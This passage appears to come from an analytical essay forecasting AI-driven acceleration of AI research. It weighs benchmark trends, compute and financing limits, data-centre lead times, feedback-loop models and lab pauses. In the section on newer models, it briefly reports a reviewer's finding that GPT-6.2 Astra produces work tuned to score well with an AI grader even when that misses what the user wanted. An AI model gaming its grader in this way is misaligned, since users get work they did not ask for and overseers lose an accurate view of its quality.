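This is good evidence against a large acceleration up to the middle of 2026, but weak evidence against a small one. If agents doubled research labour, the calculation in the previous section implies that the index would rise about 6% faster. That is less than one extra point a year, and the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide. Even the fully closed loop with r = 1 would be hard to see at first, because raising efficiency growth from 3x to 5.2x a year would add 3.6 points a year to the index, spread over several years. Three years of progress in one year would add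 about 42 points, which would be clearly visible despite measurement error.

An index could also look steady while AI progress accelerates in a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help to improve algorithms from those that matter in the wider economy. Optimising code against a clear score belongs to the first group, and AI might improve much faster at such tasks while keeping its old pace elsewhere. An index that combines many benchmarks would show only part of that acceleration.

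Labs can check internally for an acceleration, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration attributable to AI and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its findings agree with the public index.

In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, forecasters thought it unlikely that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the growth in agent use.

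Results from newer models have not yet settled the matter. By late November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on one test of long programming tasks, up from 56.3% for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A gain on one benchmark between two releases is weak evidence about the trend.

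A higher score also doesn't always mean a more useful researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new AI models on his blog, writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match the user's intent. If researchers have to spend more time specifying and checking a model's work, an extra point on the index could add less research effort than earlier points did.

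## What could slow or end a speed-up

The closed-loop calculations assumed that a lab's research compute keeps growing 3x a year. The leading labs have grown that fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't exceed 100%.

### When the largest labs run out of room

At the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation. Their revenue and funding were rising faster than those of most other buyers, so they could outbid those buyers for new capacity. Epoch AI illustrates how quickly they could run out of room to increase their share. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, the recent rate for chip sales, they reach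 80% in three years.

From then on, the largest labs' compute can grow little faster than the world's chip supply. To keep it growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, even as chips improve. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Three more doublings would take it to about 8% of today's world output.

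The largest cloud companies have recently raised their investment by about 70% a year. A dollar spent on chips also buys about 45% more performance each year, which fits with new computing power growing about 2.5x a year. If spending stopped rising, compute growth would slow but not stop. Each year's chips would still provide about 45% more computing power than the previous year's, so the total stock would eventually grow about 1.45x a year.

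### Money, power and construction

Lenders have so far paid for new capacity before the revenue arrived. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind this plan. About $34.5 billion funds more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion funds five data centres totalling 1.43 gigawatts.

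Much of this debt depends on the credit of Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more of these chips, will cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stops paying. Google supports the data-centre rents in a similar way. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't protect, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Part of the difference is because the unprotected lenders are repaid last.

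Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The evidence for this is good for deals the size of Anthropic's, but the plans are much larger. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for frontier labs through 2028. That would require up to $900 billion of debt for 20 gigawatts, at the debt per gigawatt in Anthropic's deals. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure on the first chip deal is $29 billion, so it would have to take on far more risk to guarantee the rest on the same terms.

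The labs also need enough revenue to pay the leases. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. This burst of growth may be temporary, because coding agents became good enough for wide use only around the end of 2025, and sales will slow once most potential customers have them. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in size in about six years. Unless AI transforms the economy, revenue growth has to slow before then.

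Construction may limit growth more than money does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in 2025, estimates how long each kind of expansion takes:

| Main constraint | Investment by one lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
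| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Electricity supply could slow the growth of compute. The largest American power plants, with capacities of 0.1 to 1 gigawatt, have taken two to six years to build. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts, for example, would take the equivalent of at least ten more 1-gigawatt plants.

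Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035, slowing growth from about 2.2x to 1.5x a year.

The forecast rests partly on the idea that investors wait to see whether one stage of expansion pays before they fund the next. However, Anthropic's lenders arranged much of the debt before its revenue jumped. Some projects also move much faster than usual, such as xAI's first large data centre, which it built in 122 days. But early funding only lets construction start sooner, and nobody has shown that a company can build an advanced chip factory in a few months.

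### How slower compute growth delays capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what such a slowdown would cost. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete at a given success rate. The horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In their model, it grows at the rate

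g_H = γ(g_T + g_A)

where g_T and g_A are the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They estimated γ from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in training compute. The value was 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. With training compute growing 4.5x a year and efficiency 3x, the formula gives a doubling time of seven months, in line with METR's measurement.

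They also assume that experiment compute is the only input to research, so g_A = r g_E. Under that assumption, if training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, so does the time horizon.

One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. In that forecast, agents reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success seven years later than they would have without the slowdown. Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halves, a milestone that was two years away at that point arrives two years late, and one that was four years away arrives four years late.

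The delays get longer if extra compute extends the time horizon by less and less, and there are some signs of this in the two model families. Allowing for it raises the delay for week-long tasks at 50% success from two years to seven. But two families are weak evidence for a curve that has to hold for a decade. The time horizon has also grown faster since late 2024 than the forecast assumes, so the forecast's dates are probably too late.

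The assumption about research inputs matters more here because it rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues checked what happens if human labour also contributes. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

While the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, slower growth in research compute would still slow efficiency growth even with automated labour, because efficiency growth in the closed-loop formula is proportional to compute growth. With r = 1 and a labour weight of one third, efficiency growth falls from 5.2x to 1.75x a year if research compute grows 1.45x instead of 3x.

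### A lower bar for software, with fewer inputs

Slower compute growth makes it easier for software to outpace conventional scaling, because software progress is measured against growth in training compute. But it also slows software research. The table shows how fast research labour must grow for software progress to match growth in training compute, assuming that r = 1 and labour has a third of the weight in research effort.

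| Case | Training compute | Experiment compute | Labour growth needed | Resulting growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.5x | 3x | 10x | 20x |
| Both follow chip sales | 2.5x | 2.5x | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 1.45x | 1.45x | 1.45x | 2.1x |
| Labs protect training runs | 2.5x | 1.45x | 7.4x | 6.3x |

In the second case, labs could meet the target without automation by expanding their staff at the rate they have managed since 2022, and software would match conventional scaling. But AI progress would slow even though software had overtaken compute, because effective compute would grow only 6.3x a year, compared with about 13.5x when efficiency grows 3x a year and training compute grows 4.5x.

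If growth in their total compute slows, labs could give training a larger share. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years. It would leave less compute for experiments, so research labour would have to grow much faster to compensate. A lab could instead protect its experiments and let training runs grow more slowly. This would reduce the labour growth needed without cutting research inputs, but the lab would lose any efficiency gains that depend on larger training runs.

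### When AI pays for more hardware

The money that better AI brings in could partly offset a slowdown in compute. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such economic feedback loops in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In their growth model, discoveries in one field can help research in others, while ideas in each field become harder to find.

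Cunningham and colleagues apply the theory to AI and find that acceleration sustains itself if three effects add up to more than one. If capability depends only on effective compute, and data is left out, the condition becomes

software loop + y + r × y × (weight of compute in research effort) > 1

Here y is the percentage by which output, or a single company's budget, rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first term is the loop in which better AI improves algorithms. The second is the loop in which better AI earns money for larger training runs. The third is the loop in which that money pays for experiments and AI researchers, which also improve algorithms. Together, these loops can therefore sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to sustain one alone.

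With r = 1, the earlier calibration gave 0.19 for the present software loop when AI raises only labour. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research effort, y must be above 0.49 to sustain the speed-up, which means each doubling of effective compute must raise the budget by about 40%. If AI did all the research, the software loop would be 0.33 and compute would have all the weight, so a 26% rise per doubling would be enough.

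Together, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to pass this test. Their combined revenue grew about 4.6x in 2025, while effective compute was growing perhaps 13.5x a year, which would make y about 0.59. But this probably overstates the effect of better models. Some customers were just starting to use abilities that AI already had, and investors rather than customers provided much of the companies' budgets. The two companies could also turn money into compute by buying chips that would otherwise have gone to others, which the world as a whole can't do.

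The economic loop is still extremely weak at the scale of the world economy. The two companies' revenue is about a thousandth of world output. If that revenue quadrupled, and every extra dollar added to world output, output would rise by about 0.3%. With 13.5x more effective compute, that makes y about 0.001. The loop can become strong only after AI produces a substantial share of world output.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek simulated full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere. Growth becomes explosive within six years, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, given that OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October 2026.

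The simple three-part condition also assumes that investment turns into compute in proportion to output, which leaves out the four-year wait for a chip factory. Unless AI and robots also make construction much faster, the economic loops will relieve a shortage of compute only slowly.

### The wait for the next model

Software improvements take time to come back as better research, too. After AI researchers find a better training method, the lab has to test it, train a new model with it, check that model and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this delay. He measures the strength of the feedback by

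R_AI = χa / σ

where a is how much a small gain in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that effect that survives the development process. The denominator, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes harder as ability rises. If R_AI is above one, a small extra gain leads to a larger one in a later model. If it is below one, the effect dies away.

The delay τ, from a gain in ability to its return as more productive research, determines how quickly the extra gain can grow. If v is the present pace of progress, the extra gain grows at a rate z that satisfies

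z + vσ = vσ R_AI e^(−zτ)

Research gets harder over time at a rate of vσ, which rises with the pace of research. Without a delay, the amplification would grow at a rate of z = vσ(R_AI − 1), so faster research could speed up its growth without limit. With a delay of τ, z approaches a ceiling of ln(R_AI)/τ as research gets faster.

If R_AI is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the limit is ln 1.5 / 0.5 = 0.81, or 2.25x a year. This is because two development cycles fit into a year, and each multiplies the extra gain by 1.5.

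| vσ, per year | Yearly growth of an extra gain, no delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 10 | 148x | 2.0x |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹x | 2.2x |

These figures describe how an extra gain grows relative to the path AI was already on, and don't cap the pace of progress. A lab with plenty of chips and staff could advance quickly with R_AI below one, and its progress might look no different just after R_AI passed one. Burtsev therefore argues that a benchmark trend alone can't show whether improvements are amplifying one another.

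A lab could speed up the amplification by shortening the cycle. A three-month cycle raises the limit to 5.1x a year. Shorter training runs leave less time to use the available chips, but this made little difference in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Some improvements also avoid most of the wait. For example, code that runs an existing model with less compute gives the lab more AI researchers as soon as it works. The delay matters most for improvements that require a new training run, including many that make AI researchers more capable.

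### Limits to software

Even a fast, self-sustaining speed-up slows down when software has little room left to improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI training is about four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. If software efficiency grew 3x a year, it would close this 10,000-fold gap in 8.4 years, and at 10x a year it would take four years. Progress ten times as fast as 3x a year would close the gap in about ten months. This level of efficiency is possible, since humans reach it, but it may not be the maximum.

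An acceleration can end well before software reaches its limit. Burtsev uses a simple model in which σ is inversely proportional to the remaining distance to that limit. If R_AI starts at 2 and everything else stays constant, it falls to 1 when AI is halfway to the limit. Progress continues, but improvements no longer amplify one another. A major scientific advance could move the limit further away and restart the acceleration.

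Individual parts of the software may have much lower ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Uneven progress can have the same effect as a low ceiling. In the earlier example of two necessary processes, where 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, suppose both start out equally efficient and AI triples the efficiency of only the second one each year:

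| Year | Efficiency of the improving process | Overall efficiency | Overall gain during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | |
| 1 | 3x | 1.5x | 50% |
| 2 | 9x | 1.8x | 20% |
| 3 | 27x | 1.93x | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone who studied only the improving process would see rapid growth every year, even as overall progress nearly stopped. They expect AI to help more with making models run faster, where it can easily check results, than with designing new model architectures. The spurt could resume if AI became good at the process holding the others back.

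### Improvements within agents' reach

The ability of the agents can also set a temporary limit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly. Agents pick much faster, but only up to a certain height. If h is the share within the agents' reach, the share of improvements that remain is

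h e^(−bx_H − ax_A) + (1 − h) e^(−bx_H)

where x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and b and a are the rates at which each finds improvements.

Suppose agents can find only half of the possible improvements, but find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. A lab should start by spending only on agents. Once they have found eight-ninths of the improvements within their reach, or 44% of the total, an extra dollar achieves as much when spent on people as on agents. Finding that many with people alone would have taken 2.7 times the money. From then on, the lab should spend any extra money on people, and each extra dollar finds the same fraction of the remaining improvements as it would have if agents had never existed.

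In this model, each new generation of agents produces a jump in progress rather than a permanently higher rate. Running a second agent on the same problem adds little, because the first has already found most of what either can find. In the Jones equation, by contrast, more automated labour always adds to research effort. The model also explains how agents can outperform people for the first few hours of a project and still be unable to replace them.

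Evidence from early 2026 is fairly consistent with this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training code for a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. He called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, people contributed a new optimiser that cut training time by 21%, while two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1% each.

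Cunningham and Shetty very roughly estimate that the agents of March 2026 could advance such problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before stalling. Agents' progress also levelled off in METR's NanoGPT experiment. Both findings concern small, heavily optimised programs, where people had already made many of the easy improvements.

In practice, the jumps may blend into smooth growth because companies release new AI models every few months and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. The model also leaves out the help agents give people with improvements that agents can't find alone. The limit rises as agents improve, and their progress can sustain itself if each generation makes a larger improvement to its successor than the previous generation did. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can find, which nobody has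 measured.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow research on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause after a safety incident. Such pauses have been short so far, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But regular pauses would lengthen the development cycle. In the example with an R_AI of 1.5, adding a month to a six-month cycle lowers the limit on amplification from 2.25x to 2.0x a year.

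A pause at one lab may also affect the others, because labs learn from one another's work. Burtsev shows that improvements can amplify across a group of labs even when R_AI is below one inside each of them. Suppose a gain at either of two labs leads to a later gain 0.7 times as large at the same lab and 0.4 times as large at the other. These add up to 1.1, so the gains grow. If the labs became more secretive and the effect on the other lab fell to 0.2, the total would drop to 0.9 and the gains would fade. If one lab stopped its research, the other would have only its own 0.7, and its gains would fade too.
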